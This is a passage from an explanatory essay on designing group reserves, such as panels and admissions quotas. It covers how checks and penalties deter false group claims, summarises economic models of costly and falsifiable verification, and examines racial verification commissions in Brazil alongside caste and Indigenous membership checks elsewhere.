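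An allocation can be fair between individuals but not between groups. Suppose one area has one paper, another has two, and there are five equally good reviewers. Giving one reviewer to the first area's paper and two to each of the second area's papers is fair between individuals, because removing a reviewer from either of the second area's papers would leave it with one. It isn't fair between areas, because the second area would still average one and a half reviewers per paper after losing one, while the first area has only one. Giving two reviewers to the first area's paper, and two and one to the second area's papers, meets both standards.

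Scarlett and colleagues assign reviewers one at a time. Each step selects the area with the fewest reviewers per paper, then the paper in that area with the fewest reviewers, and gives that paper the best remaining reviewer for it. If each reviewer suits all papers in an area equally well, the assignment meets both standards. Otherwise, it still meets the individual standard, but the guarantee between areas is only a third as strong.

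They also consider group stability, which concerns whether people would rather have joined another group, and report that their methods achieve a relaxed version of it. When everybody values the items alike, their method first makes one bundle per person without looking at groups, always adding the most valuable remaining item to the least valuable bundle. The groups then take turns choosing bundles. Declaring another group can therefore change which bundle a person gets but not what the bundles are worth. The better of any two bundles exceeds the other by no more than the value of its own least valuable item, so nobody can gain more than that by switching groups.

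With four papers and six reviewers worth 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3, the method makes bundles worth 10, 8, 10 (7 + 3) and 9 (5 + 4). An author who declares a different area can gain at most 2, which is less than the weakest reviewer's value of 3.

The bound is small only if each item is worth little. If the reviewers were worth 100, 1, 1 and 1, one paper would get a bundle worth 100 and the others would get bundles worth 1, so an author might gain 99 by choosing another area. For the admissions office, a bound of one item would allow a gain of a whole place.

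## Setting the rate of checks and the size of penalties

When a rule lets people gain by claiming a false label, the designer can make lying unprofitable by checking some claims and penalising the false ones. Checks cost money and sometimes reject honest people, so the designer wants to know the smallest number that will deter lying.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an authority checks each claim to the favoured label with probability p, and a check always reveals the truth. Let v be the value of a place to the applicant, L their chance of a place if they lie and no check exposes them, and H their chance if they tell the truth. A liar whom a check exposes loses the place and pays a penalty F. Lying doesn't pay if

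(1 − p) × L × v − p × F ≤ H × v,

which is the same as

p ≥ (L − H) / (L + F/v).

In the climate panel, a lone liar raised their chance of a seat from 8/96 to 2/5. Organisers can't check opinions about climate change, so suppose the scarce group is country residents instead, with the same numbers, and that organisers can check addresses. If a liar who is caught only loses the seat, organisers have to check about 79% of claims to remove the incentive to lie. If the liar also faces a penalty equal to the value of a seat, checking 23% is enough.

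The admissions office has a harder problem because an applicant from group A with a score of 80 has no chance under the true label and is certain of a place under label B. The condition therefore becomes p ≥ 1/(1 + F/v). Without a penalty, the office has to check everyone who would win a place under label B.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the place's value | Panel, if organisers check claimants | Panel, if they check only winners | Admissions office, winners |
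|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 53% | 67% |
| 1 | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 3% | 8% | 10% |

If the organisers check only the people drawn for the panel, a liar who isn't drawn faces no penalty, so the rate of checks among winners has to be higher, at least (1 − H/L)/(1 + F/v). This still takes fewer checks in total, because there are fewer winners than claimants. With a penalty equal to the value of a seat, checking 23% of five claimants takes 1.1 checks on average, and checking 40% of two winners takes 0.8. Without a penalty, the averages are 4.0 and 1.6 checks.

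The penalties in the table are relative to what the place is worth to the person tempted to lie. If one volunteer values a seat twice as much as another, the same fine is half as large relative to its value to them, and the organisers would have to check 35% of claims instead of 23%. Banning liars from future rounds has a similar weakness, because people with no honest chance of a place lose little from a ban, and at the admissions office those are the people who gain most by lying.

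A rate of checks that is too low to stop the first liar can still limit how many follow, because each new liar lowers the chances of the others. If the organisers check 15% of claims and the penalty equals the value of a seat, three people would gain by lying but a fourth wouldn't, whereas sixteen could gain without checks. With three liars, the four honest members of the scarce group would keep a little more than one of their two seats.

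The condition also assumes that everybody would lie for any gain. In the Brazilian evidence, most people who could gain by switching didn't, so a lower rate of checks might keep switching tolerable. Nobody has measured how the share of switchers responds to the rate of checks, so a designer who sets a lower rate than the condition requires would be guessing how many people will switch.

If the checks work, they find only honest people, and the authority will be tempted to stop paying for them. Applicants who expect this will start lying again. The economic models below avoid the problem by assuming that the designer commits to a rule in advance.

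### When checks make mistakes

If a check exposes only a share d of false claims, a liar is caught with probability pd instead of p, so the authority has to divide every rate in the table by d. If d is 80%, the organisers of the panel need to check 28% of claims instead of 23% when the penalty equals the value of a seat. Without a penalty, they need to check 99% instead of 79%, and if d is below 79%, even checking every claim is not enough.

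Checks can also wrongly reject honest claimants. Suppose the admissions office has 20 honest winners under label B, and its checks expose every liar but wrongly reject 5% of true members.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the place's value | Checks | Honest winners wrongly rejected, on average | Loss to each of them, in places | Total expected loss, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
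| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

A larger penalty lets the office check less often, but the total expected harm to honest people still equals the number of honest winners times e/d. Fewer of them are wrongly penalized, but each loses more. To reduce the total harm, the office needs more accurate checks or an appeal that corrects mistakes. It could also penalize only claims it can prove were deliberate lies, and just withdraw the place in doubtful cases. Some liars would then escape the penalty, so the office would have to check more often.

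Checks can also make true members of B, the people the rule is for, hide their label for fear of a mistake. By the formula, a true member still does better on average by claiming, as long as e is smaller than d. But someone who couldn't bear a penalty worth nine places might reasonably stay silent.

### What a check is worth

If the office checks nobody and a tenth of the people who would gain by switching do so, true members of B lose 11 of their 20 places. Ten checks prevent this if the penalty equals the value of a place. The office should therefore pay for the checks if each costs less than 1.1 times what it would pay to return one place to group B. This limit falls to 1.0 times if the office counts the harm from mistaken rejections as one lost place. If only 2.4% of the people who would gain by switching do so, group B loses about three places and the limit is about 0.3 times.

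Without a penalty, the office gets much less for its money, because a liar loses nothing by trying. If the same tenth still apply under label B, the office must check about 34 claims to find 20 true members. Each check is then worthwhile only if it costs less than a third of the value of a returned place.

### Lies that some people can't tell

A requirement for documents can rule out some lies altogether and leave others unrestricted, rather than exposing lies with some probability. In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont modelled this as partially verifiable information. Each person has a true type, such as an income band, and can report only certain types, always including the true one. They asked when a designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which everybody tells the truth. Their condition is that if one type can pass as a second, and the second as a third, then the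 first can also pass as the third.

An example shows what goes wrong without the condition. Suppose families have high, middle or low incomes, and each can hide just enough money to look one band poorer. A city wants to help middle-income and low-income families but not rich ones. If it pays everyone who reports a middle or low income, rich families will report a middle income and get paid. If it pays only those who report a low income, middle-income families will lie and get paid along with low-income families, but rich families can't pass as low-income. The second rule gives the city exactly the result it wants, but only because middle-income families lie. No rule under which everyone reports honestly can do the same, because a rich family can always copy a middle-income family's report.

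The condition always holds when there are only two labels, since there is no third label to switch to. It also holds when people can hide any of their labels but can't fake one, because someone who can hide one label and then another can hide both at once.

### Checking only strong claims

In Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, the designer chooses whom to check, and every check costs something. A designer has one good, and each applicant privately knows how much value the designer would get from giving it to them. A check reveals that value exactly. No money changes hands, and the only punishment is losing the good. The best rule works like this:

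1. Pick one favoured applicant and a threshold.
2. For every other applicant, subtract the cost of checking them from the value they report. If none of the results exceeds the threshold, give the good to the favoured applicant without a check.
3. Otherwise, compare everybody in the same way, including the favoured applicant. Check the one with the highest result, and give them the good if their claim is true.

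No applicant gains by lying, because the favoured applicant wins without a check only when their own report makes no difference, and the others can win only by passing a check.

The threshold depends on what the designer expects from the favoured applicant. Write t for that applicant's value and c for the cost of checking them. The designer finds the number t* that solves

E(t) = E(max{t, t*}) − c,

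where E means the average, and sets the threshold at t* − c. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a check costs 2, t* is 20 and the threshold is 18. If a check costs 8, t* is 40 and the threshold is 32, so more applicants lose to the favoured one without a hearing. When applicants differ, the designer should favour the one with the highest threshold, who tends to be expensive to check or to have a more predictable value. When they are all alike, it can choose the favoured one at random.

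A public office could hardly defend favouring one applicant. Ben-Porath and colleagues themselves note that people may suspect a designer of bias. What does carry over to group labels is a formula from their proof. For any claim,

chance of winning after a check = chance of winning − lowest chance of any honest applicant.

In the panel, this is 40% − 8.3% = 31.7 points, or 79% of the chance of winning. So the deterrence condition without a penalty also gives the fewest checks that keep people honest. The extension to fines divides the rate by 1 + F/v, which gives the 40% of winners in the first table.

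According to the formula, the organisers can check fewer winners without raising penalties if they give people outside the favoured group a better chance. If they guaranteed the scarce group one seat instead of two, a liar would have a 20% chance and an honest volunteer 9.4%, so checking 53% of winners would be enough instead of 79%.

In the model, applicants gain from being expensive to check, because the designer then checks them less often. An office that accepts hard-to-verify claims with little scrutiny will therefore receive more of them.

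Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule is still close to the best when checks are almost perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the designer should give the good to whoever looks best beforehand. They do not settle the cases in between, which probably include checks on ancestry or appearance.

An office may also have staff for only a fixed number of checks. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider m identical goods and a designer who can check at most k people, where k is less than m. In the best rule, an applicant gets a good in one of three ways:

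- their value is above a cutoff and among the m highest;
- their value is above a lower cutoff and among the k highest;
- they win one of the remaining goods in a lottery.

The lottery helps use up the goods, and without penalties it also discourages lying. People with weak claims can win honestly only through the lottery, and they would risk losing that chance if they lied.

### When the penalty can't exceed the prize

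Sometimes an authority learns that a label was false only after it has allocated the place. A university that finds out in a student's second year can expel her, but she keeps the benefit of her first year. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models this case. Several applicants compete for one prize, and each privately knows how much value the designer would get from choosing them. After choosing, the designer learns the truth about the winner and can destroy a fraction c of what the prize is worth to the winner. The fraction c can also represent the probability that the designer discovers the lie.

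If the designer gives the prize to whoever claims the highest value, everybody claims the maximum and the result is a plain lottery. To keep people honest, the rule has to satisfy

honest chance ≥ (1 − c) × best chance from lying

for every applicant. This forces the designer to give weak applicants some chance and to limit the chances of the strongest.

With many applicants, the best rule is a shortlist. The designer sets a threshold, shortlists everybody who reports a value above it and a random fraction of the others, and draws the winner from the shortlist. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and c is 0.75, as when a university exposes a lie after the first year of a four-year course. The threshold is then 66.7. With four applicants, those above the threshold have a 50% chance each and those below it 12.5%, a ratio of four to one. The average value of the winner is 66.7, compared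 with 50 in a plain lottery. The average would be the same with 400 applicants, because everybody's chances shrink in proportion and the ratio can't rise above four to one.

When there are very few applicants, the designer does better with a kind of auction. Applicants report a value between a floor and a ceiling, and the highest report wins, with ties broken at random. The floor and ceiling limit how much anyone can gain by exaggerating.

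For group labels, the condition is that a false claim may raise a person's chance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − c). In the panel, lying multiplies a volunteer's chance by 4.8, so the organisers need c to be at least 79%. If they usually discover lies halfway through the assembly, so that c is 50%, they can deter lying only by cutting the scarce group's guarantee from two seats to an average of about 0.9. The admissions office can't satisfy the condition with its present rule, because an applicant from A with a score of 80 has no chance if honest and gains from any lie that leaves them with part of a place. The office would have to check before admission, add a penalty outside the prize, or give such applicants a chance in a lottery.

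### Labels that people can fake at a price

So far, lying has cost nothing until a check exposed it. Many false labels cost money or effort to create, such as a rented address or a forged certificate. If faking the label costs K, whether or not a check exposes it, the deterrence condition becomes

p ≥ (L − H − K/v) / (L + F/v).

If a false address costs a fifth of what a seat on the panel is worth, rather than nothing, the organisers can check fewer claims. The share they need to check falls from 79% to 29% when there is no penalty, and from 23% to 8% when the penalty equals the value of a seat.

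Some labels, such as income or the severity of an illness, come in degrees, and faking a large difference is usually harder than faking a small one. For such labels, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) prove in *Test Design under Falsification* that the best rule relies on some people faking. Their main example is car emissions tests, which manufacturers have cheated with software that detects the test.

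Suppose a city wants to give a benefit to everybody whose true need scores at least 50 out of 100, and exaggerating by one point costs a tenth of the benefit's value. If the city sets the cutoff at 50, people with true scores between 40 and 50 exaggerate and get the benefit. If it sets the cutoff at 60, exaggerating is just worthwhile for a person with a true score of 50, but not for a person with 49. The benefit then goes to exactly the people the city wants to help, but those with true scores between 50 and 60 have to exaggerate at their own expense to get it.

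When faking is easy, the city can't separate people as cleanly. If the burden of exaggerating by one point equaled only a hundredth of the benefit's value, the best cutoff would be 100, and every eligible person would exaggerate up to it. To stop ineligible people from doing the same, the city would have to give them some chance of getting the benefit, such as 30% for somebody with a true score of 30. If faking were no burden at all, the city would learn nothing from the scores and would have to treat everybody alike.

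An office gains nothing by tolerating lies when a label has only two values. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that honest rules do as well as rules that tolerate lies when there are two possible true states, which matches Green and Laffont's condition.

### Why insist on honesty all the same

Even for labels with many degrees, a designer may prefer a rule under which nobody wants to fake. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) defines a rule as falsification-proof if, for any two scores, the difference in the chance of a prize is no larger than the cost of faking the higher score, as a share of the prize's value. In the city's example, the chance can rise by at most ten percentage points for each point of need. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best such rule gives the benefit to nobody below 45 and everybody above 55, with the chance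 rising steadily from 0 to 100% in between. The table compares the rules, with costs as shares of the benefit's value.

| True score | Cutoff at 50 | Cutoff at 60 | Gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Gets it, pays 0.8 to fake | Doesn't get it | 0% chance |
| 47 | Gets it, pays 0.3 | Doesn't get it | 20% chance |
| 50 | Gets it | Gets it, pays 1.0 | 50% chance |
| 53 | Gets it | Gets it, pays 0.7 | 80% chance |
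| 58 | Gets it | Gets it, pays 0.2 | 100% chance |

The gradual rule makes mistakes near the threshold that the cutoff at 60 avoids. If the city values each award by how far the person's need lies above or below 50, the mistakes reduce the total value by about 0.3%. Applicants as a whole gain about 11%, after subtracting what they would have spent on faking, and none of them does worse on average. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove more generally that nobody does worse when the cost per point doesn't rise as people exaggerate more.

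The trade-off can be more lopsided than this. With one of the cost functions studied, the honest rule raises applicants' total gain by as much as 144%, while the designer loses 6.25% of the allocation's value. With another, the figures are 209% and 4.4%. These percentages measure different things, so a designer still has to decide how much the applicants' gain matters.

They also work out when the honest rule is best overall, counting the welfare of applicants and the harm that faking does to others. In the city's example, two weights measure these in points of need. The first is the value of giving an applicant the benefit for their own sake, and the second is the harm to others from faking that costs the applicant as much as the benefit is worth. The honest rule, with the eligibility threshold lowered by the first weight, is certain to be best if the two weights add up to at least ten points.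 It is also more likely to be best when faking is expensive or when the score is a poor guide to who deserves the benefit.

The harm to others can be large. Perez-Richet and Skreta's slides, *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, report that organ donations fell by 20% to 40% after German courts convicted transplant providers of exaggerating how ill their patients were. Faking also favours people who are good at it. The slides cite research showing that richer households did most of the address manipulation in school admissions, at the expense of honest applicants. Boston and Chicago abandoned a method of assigning school places partly because parents could manipulate it.

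A group label is usually all or nothing, so the closest case is a fixed cost of faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) show in their online appendix that the honest rule can then jump at the threshold by as much as that cost. If the cost is at least the value of the prize, even a sharp cutoff gives nobody a reason to fake. For the panel, the jump is the 32-point gain from lying, so a false address would have to cost about a third of the value of a seat to deter lying. For the admissions office, a false label would have to cost as much as a place is worth.

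Checks and penalties need to be strong enough to deter the people who want the prize most and can fake most cheaply, because a rule that deters them deters everybody else. The average cost of a forged certificate will therefore overstate what it costs these people. The fullest version of the theory, which includes several groups and quotas, assumes that people can fake their scores but not their group. In that version, when members of one group get better at faking, the other group can gain places, because the first group's scores become less useful to the designer. If a quota already fixes the second group's share, nothing changes for its members.

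## Who decides a person's group: verification in practice

The formulas for checks and penalties treat a person's true group as a fact that a check either finds or misses. This works for an address, but less well for a group without clear boundaries, because two honest checkers can disagree about the same applicant. Brazil has checked membership in such groups on a large scale, for the racial quotas in its public universities and civil service.

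### From self-declaration to commissions

Most Brazilian universities that adopted racial quotas in the 2000s let applicants declare their own race. Supporters preferred self-declaration partly because opponents called quotas a threat to people's privacy and identity (Moraes Silva, Toste Daflon and Giraut 2023, *Seeing Race Like a State*). By the early 2010s, black student groups were complaining that people whom everyone saw as white were taking reserved places, and asked universities to check applicants' declarations.

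When the Supreme Court upheld the University of Brasília's quotas in 2012, the judge who led the case wrote that a university could rely on self-declaration, on classification by other people, or on both. A 2016 directive required federal employers to check declarations, and a 2018 ruling required their panels to judge appearance alone. Universities didn't have to do the same for undergraduates, but many did. Three federal institutions had a permanent commission in 2016, and by early 2019 Moraes Silva and colleagues counted 35, about a third of all federal institutions.

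### What a commission does

The current procedure for federal jobs comes from Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos' *Instrução Normativa Conjunta MGI/MIR/MPI Nº 261, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025). Employers reserve 25% of positions for people who are black or mixed-race, and fill them like this:

1. Applicants declare their race when they register and say whether they want to compete for a reserved position.
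2. Those who do well enough in the exams appear before five people, who have taken a course on racial equality and differ in gender, colour and, where possible, home region. The organisers film the applicant.
3. Each member fills in a form alone, without talking to the others or to the applicant, who may not argue their case. Members consider only how the applicant looks that day. They must ignore ancestry, old photographs, medical and genetic reports, and the decisions of other panels.
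4. The majority decides. A rejected applicant can appeal to three other people, who watch the film and read the panel's opinion and the written appeal.
5. If both panels reject the applicant but neither is unanimous, the applicant's own declaration stands.

Applicants whose claims are rejected can still compete for the open positions if their marks are good enough. They lose more than the reserved place only if the authorities establish fraud or bad faith. A failed claim therefore usually carries no penalty, and without penalties the authorities have to check everyone who might win a reserved place, as they do here.

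The fifth step changes the results a great deal. Suppose panel members are drawn at random from all possible evaluators, some share of whom would see a given applicant as black or mixed-race, and every rejected applicant appeals.

| Evaluators who would see the applicant as black or mixed-race | Rejected by one panel of five | Rejected by that panel and by a majority on appeal | Rejected under the 2025 rules |
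|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| 20% | 94% | 84% | 61% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Under the 2025 rules, panels almost always accept an applicant whom half of evaluators would see as black, and still reject nearly everyone whom hardly any evaluators would see as black. The downside is that an applicant whom four in five evaluators would see as white keeps the label 39% of the time. Real panels probably reject more often than the last column shows, because the appeal members read the first panel's opinion and may be influenced by it.

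The choice of members also reflects a view about who can recognise race. Moraes Silva and colleagues found the membership rules of 30 universities, of which 28 used their own staff and 15 mentioned people from social movements or other civil groups. Many asked members to take a course on race. But one administrator told them that if the aim is to learn how society sees people, ordinary citizens, perhaps including some who discriminate, should judge as a jury does.

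### How many claims fail, and how often judges disagree

Detailed counts are rare. The best come from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, whose first commission reviewed 1,549 students accepted through racial quotas in 2020. The commission rejected 306 (24%) of the 1,270 who came to their interviews. Of those rejected, 296 appealed and 98 won, which lowered the final rejection rate to 16%.

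If the final decisions were right, the first round wrongly rejected 98 of 1,062 rightful claimants, or about 9%, compared with the 5% assumed in the earlier calculation for the admissions office. It is harder to tell why 279 students never came. Some may have known their claim would fail, and others may have been rightful claimants who dreaded the interview or had a place elsewhere.

Even the total number of candidates the panels rejected is missing for the largest recent contest, the unified exam for federal jobs first held in 2024. Yuri Costa, a federal public defender who was handling complaints about the exam, said his office didn't know the number, Brasil de Fato reported.

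Different panels can reach opposite conclusions about the same person. João Braga de Sousa Filho failed the racial quota check for a job at the labour court in Ceará but passed months later at the labour court in Sergipe, according to DOL's *Candidato tem cota racial negada no CE e aceita em Sergipe; entenda* (2026). The management ministry, which ran the unified exam, acknowledged that its panels had rejected people approved by other panels, and said that each assessment is independent.

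That reply appears in MPF and DPU's *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025* (2025), a joint critique by federal prosecutors and public defenders. They objected that rejected candidates were told only that they were "not classified", couldn't see the panel's opinion or the photographs, and couldn't attach documents to an appeal. The organisers had also published the evaluators' names only the night before. The ministry answered that the rules at the time didn't require reasons, and that omitting them spared candidates embarrassment. It refused to reopen the cases, but the rules changed two months later. Panels must now write an opinion that meets minimum content requirements, and candidates can see their own recording. Governo Federal's *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025) adds that a candidate's declaration stands if the panel records a reasonable doubt about their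 appearance.

Courts also disagree with commissions, though nobody seems to have counted how often. In 2018, 21 of the 53 federal universities that answered a newspaper's questions had received reports of fraud, and 595 students were under investigation. Most of these students lost their enrolment, but many returned after going to court. The Brazilian Report describes two teenagers who lost their places at the University of São Paulo after panels judged by video that they weren't mixed-race. A state court ordered the university to readmit one of them while his case continued.

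In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that judges may review a panel's decision in order to protect the applicant's right to respond. TRF6's *Informativo N. 044/2025* (2025), a bulletin from a federal appeals court, reproduces the ruling. Whether the panel's criteria and reasons were adequate is a question of fact that depends on the rules of each contest, so there is no national standard for how panels should assess applicants.

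Candidates are still contesting both rounds of the unified exam. In *O impasse da heteroidentificação*, Lavocat (2026) interviewed two candidates whom panels had rejected. Helena Oliveira, a 56-year-old social worker, says that she and everyone around her have always seen her as black. Raphael Ribeiro had come first for a psychologist's post. João Pedro Campos, the lawyer for Oliveira and six others, says that evaluators looked at each candidate for a few seconds. He wants the government to settle the lawsuits by giving the candidates jobs. He says that a majority could reject a candidate in the first round, while rejection in the second required a unanimous panel. The general rules are slightly less generous to candidates than the second-round rule, since only one of the two panels has to be unanimous.

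### Why black students asked for checks

In September 2016 an organisation of black students at the Federal University of Pelotas reported 32 students, mostly in prestigious courses, as white people who had entered through the racial quotas. The university's commission examined the medical students, and in December the university expelled 24 of them. Lima Nunes and Santos (2019) stress in *Sistema de cuotas, fraudes e híper-racismo en Brasil* that universities generally acted on such cases only after black movements and individual complainants had discovered them.

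Lima Nunes and Santos defend commissions by arguing that people form their sense of identity through exchange with others, so a person's declaration of race needs some agreement from the people around them. A student can therefore be wrong about their race without lying, and Lima Nunes and Santos accept that some of the white students who took reserved places didn't know how Brazilian racial categories work. They still count the result as discrimination, because each of these places was lost to a black, mixed-race or Indigenous student.

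Lima Nunes and Santos are angriest at the judges. When expelled students sued, most judges treated them as the victims, and in the Pelotas judgments they examined, no judge considered the students who had missed out. I think this is the strongest point in the article, and it is easy to see why judges overlook those students.

The expelled student in court is an identifiable person with a half-finished degree, while the person who would otherwise have had the place may not know they missed out.

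The article also reports that the commissions confirmed most of the complaints. This is limited evidence of fraud, because the commissions' own judgement defines which claims are false. The size of the problem before 2016 remains uncertain for the same reason.

### What the checks do to the group

Moraes Silva and colleagues don't oppose commissions, but they describe three drawbacks. The first affects people of mixed appearance. In 2019, 47% of Brazilians called themselves mixed-race, a category with no clear boundaries, and commissions reject applicants who call themselves mixed-race more often than those who call themselves black. Black movements had spent decades urging everyone with African ancestry to claim it, but student campaigns now treat a claim based on a black grandparent as a form of fraud.

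Treating appearance as something a checker can read off a body causes another problem. In 2016 a federal institute in Pará gave its evaluators a form covering the shape of the nose, jaw and skull and the colour of the gums. Critics compared it to nineteenth-century eugenics, and the scandal helped to bring about the 2018 ruling. Yet the prosecutors and defenders who criticised the unified exam recommended standard scales for skin tone, hair texture and facial features, because panels without shared criteria contradict each other. Every panel has faced a trade-off, since written criteria make decisions more consistent and easier to appeal but also bring back the measuring that people found degrading.

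Letting applicants speak favours those who know which stories to tell. One early commission accepted a light-skinned blonde woman after she explained that she had needed to straighten her hair to get a sales job. The 2025 rules prevent this by keeping applicants silent, but candidates at universities that used silent inspections have called them humiliating.

Finally, verification fits poorly with the purpose of the quotas. They included mixed-race people because research showed that non-white people in Brazil were disadvantaged as a group compared with white people, whatever any one of them had experienced. A commission instead judges whether each applicant is likely to face discrimination, so a remedy for a wrong done to a group comes to depend on a test of individuals.

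Verification may deter some people who are entitled to claim a group. One study of a federal university in southern Brazil found that fewer applicants declared themselves black or mixed-race after commissions began, though a drop in false claims would have the same effect. Moraes Silva and colleagues suspect that poorer mixed-race students are the most likely to give up, because they are less used to describing themselves in the terms a panel expects.

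### Certificates in India

Indian authorities check caste mainly through documents. A local official certifies a family's caste or tribe, and colleges and employers accept the certificate. Nobody has to inspect the applicant, but the method depends on officials and applicants being honest. In 2017 the government told parliament that 1,832 people had allegedly obtained public jobs with false caste certificates, of whom 276 had been suspended or dismissed.

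The Supreme Court had tried to tighten the system in *Kumari Madhuri Patil* (1994), a case about two sisters who had won college places as members of a Scheduled Tribe with a name similar to that of a caste. The Court told states to set up committees whose investigators would visit families, examine school records and, for tribes, ask about deities, marriage customs and burials. Claims again depended partly on showing the expected customs. In 2023 the Court held that this test of custom can't decide a claim by itself, since families who move to cities may lose their traditions.

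The penalties are stricter than in Brazil. In 2017 the Court ruled that people whose certificates prove false lose the job or degree they gained with them, even if they acted in good faith. Someone whose grandparents' group was recorded wrongly can therefore lose a job over a mistake nobody in the family knew about.

### Descent and recognition by a community

Brazil's 2025 rules verify Indigenous applicants differently from black applicants. A mostly Indigenous committee examines documents, such as a statement of membership signed by at least three members of the applicant's people, and nobody judges the applicant's appearance.

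In the United States, tribal nations decide who their citizens are, often by descent from people on a historical list. The result can differ greatly from self-declaration. In 2020 the three federally recognised Cherokee nations had about 460,000 citizens, while more than 1.5 million people called themselves Cherokee in the census. Many of those who are not citizens of these nations probably believe a family story about Cherokee ancestors, and some do have such ancestors.

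Several Canadian universities relied on self-declaration of Indigenous identity, but began asking for proof after a series of claims by academics were exposed as false. Evidence of descent can also be false. In 2021 the broadcaster CBC reported that a letter supporting about 1,000 claims to Algonquin ancestry was probably fake.

Communities can also exclude people with a good claim. In 2007 Cherokee Nation voters removed the citizenship of most descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved, and a federal court did not uphold the descendants' rights until 2017. In Canada, from the 1950s to the 1980s, welfare authorities took many Indigenous children from their families and placed them with white families. As adults, they may have the ancestry but know nobody who can vouch for them.

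### Comparing the methods

No study has tried these methods on the same applicants, so the table rests on the cases above.

| | Self-declaration | Panel judging appearance | Certificates | Descent and community recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | Anyone willing to lie | Mostly borderline cases | Forged papers and dishonest officials | Forged or mistaken family histories |
| False rejections | Almost none | People of mixed appearance | Families without records | People cut off from the community or excluded by it |
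| Cost | Almost nothing | Up to eight evaluators per applicant, plus lawsuits | Low, until someone disputes a certificate | Family research and the community's time |
| Dignity | People describe themselves | Strangers inspect them | Little intrusion, except in investigations | Members decide, but applicants reveal family history |
| Rightful claimants who stay away | Few | Probably some, especially poorer mixed-race people | Those who can't get papers | Those with no community contacts |

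An office could combine methods by accepting every declaration at first and sending only doubtful cases to a panel. This would save money and spare most people an inspection. But somebody would have to decide who looks doubtful, and mixed-race applicants would again bear most of the burden.

### Which group is the true one

The Brazilian sociologist Oracy Nogueira argued in the 1950s that racial prejudice follows appearance in Brazil and descent in the United States. The same person could therefore be white in Brazil and black in the United States. Both labels would be correct, because a person's "true group" can mean how they see themselves, how others treat them, or whom they descend from.

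The purpose of a rule should decide which meaning applies. If a reserve is meant to offset discrimination that people face today, eligibility should depend on how others see them, and a panel is a reasonable if clumsy way to find out. A Supreme Court judge made this point in 2012, when he wrote that Brasília's commission was there to make sure the programme reached the people it was for, not to define who is black in Brazil.

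If a rule is meant to repair losses that families pass down, such as land or education, descent matters more. Moraes Silva and colleagues mention an applicant to Brazil's diplomatic school who pointed to his black grandfather after a panel had rejected him. Discrimination against the grandfather might have reduced the chances of the applicant and his father, whatever the applicant looks like. If a rule carries out an agreement with a people, that people should decide who belongs to it. If a citizens' assembly wants members who think of themselves as religious, only the candidates can say whether they do.

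Using one definition of a group to set the size of a reserve and another to fill it causes problems. Brazil bases its universities' racial reserves on how many people in each state call themselves black, mixed-race or Indigenous, but commissions judge most applicants by appearance. If half of a state's people declare one of these labels and the commissions would accept four fifths of them, then 40% of the population competes for 50% of the places, a quarter more than their numbers would justify. An audit has the same problem, because outside evaluators classed far fewer of the deputies elected in 2022 as Afro-Brazilian than had declared themselves to be.

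The admissions office should therefore write down what its reserve is for before it decides how to verify claims. It should use one definition of group B to set the number of places, judge claims and audit the results. The woman with one grandparent from B, who first ticked the box when the reserve began, belongs to the group if the reserve is meant to make up for property taken from her grandparent's generation. She doesn't belong if it is meant to make up for how employers treat people who look like members of B and nobody has ever taken her for one.

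## Replacing a group label with something harder to change

An office that can't settle who belongs to group B, or can't afford the panels, may prefer to reserve places for people from certain districts, schools or low-income families. Economists call an attribute a "tag" when a state uses it to direct help. The term comes from a 1978 paper by George Akerlof, which appears in a later collection as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). Akerlof compared a negative income tax, which pays people according to their income alone, with a system that gives better terms to groups who are needy on average.

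A tag can lower the tax rate needed to support people who earn nothing. Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom ten earn nothing and 90 earn $20,000 each, and the state wants everyone to have at least $5,000. If it looks only at income, it can pay $5,000 to everybody and recover the money with a tax on earnings. That costs $500,000, which requires a tax of about 28% on total earnings of $1.8 million. If the ten people who earn nothing have a tag such as blindness, the state can pay only them, and the rate falls below 3%. If 20 earners acquire the tag, the rate rises to about 8%, and if everybody acquires it, the rate returns to 28%.

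### Tracking need against resisting change

A tag that nobody can change may still be a poor one, because the wrong people may already have it. Suppose the admissions office fills 80 open places by score, which puts the open cutoff at 90, and then fills 20 places that it reserves for people with a tag. Let h be the share of group B who have the tag and f the share of group A, at every score. The cutoff t for the reserved places then solves

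2.5h(80 − t) + 8f(90 − t) = 20.

When h is 1, this becomes the earlier equation for switching, with f in place of s. A member of A who has always lived in the favoured district takes a reserved place from group B just as a switcher would, but without misrepresenting anything.

| Places reserved for | Share of B with the tag | Share of A with the tag | Places that go to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, and nobody switches | 100% | 0% | 20 |
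| Group B, and a tenth of gainers switch | 100% | 10% | 9 |
| One district | 70% | 4% | 14 |
| The same district, after another 5% of A move in | 70% | 9% | 9 |
| Low-income families | 60% | 20% | 2 |

The income tag does worst, even if nobody fakes their income. Group A is four times as large as B and has higher scores, so its low-income members win most of the places. The shares are invented, but real income quotas have a similar weakness. Zeidan and colleagues conclude that reserves based on income alone don't do enough to make the student body more diverse in Brazil.

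The district does better than a group label when a tenth of gainers abuse the label, but it loses this advantage once about 5% of group A move into it, so the choice depends on how many people would move.

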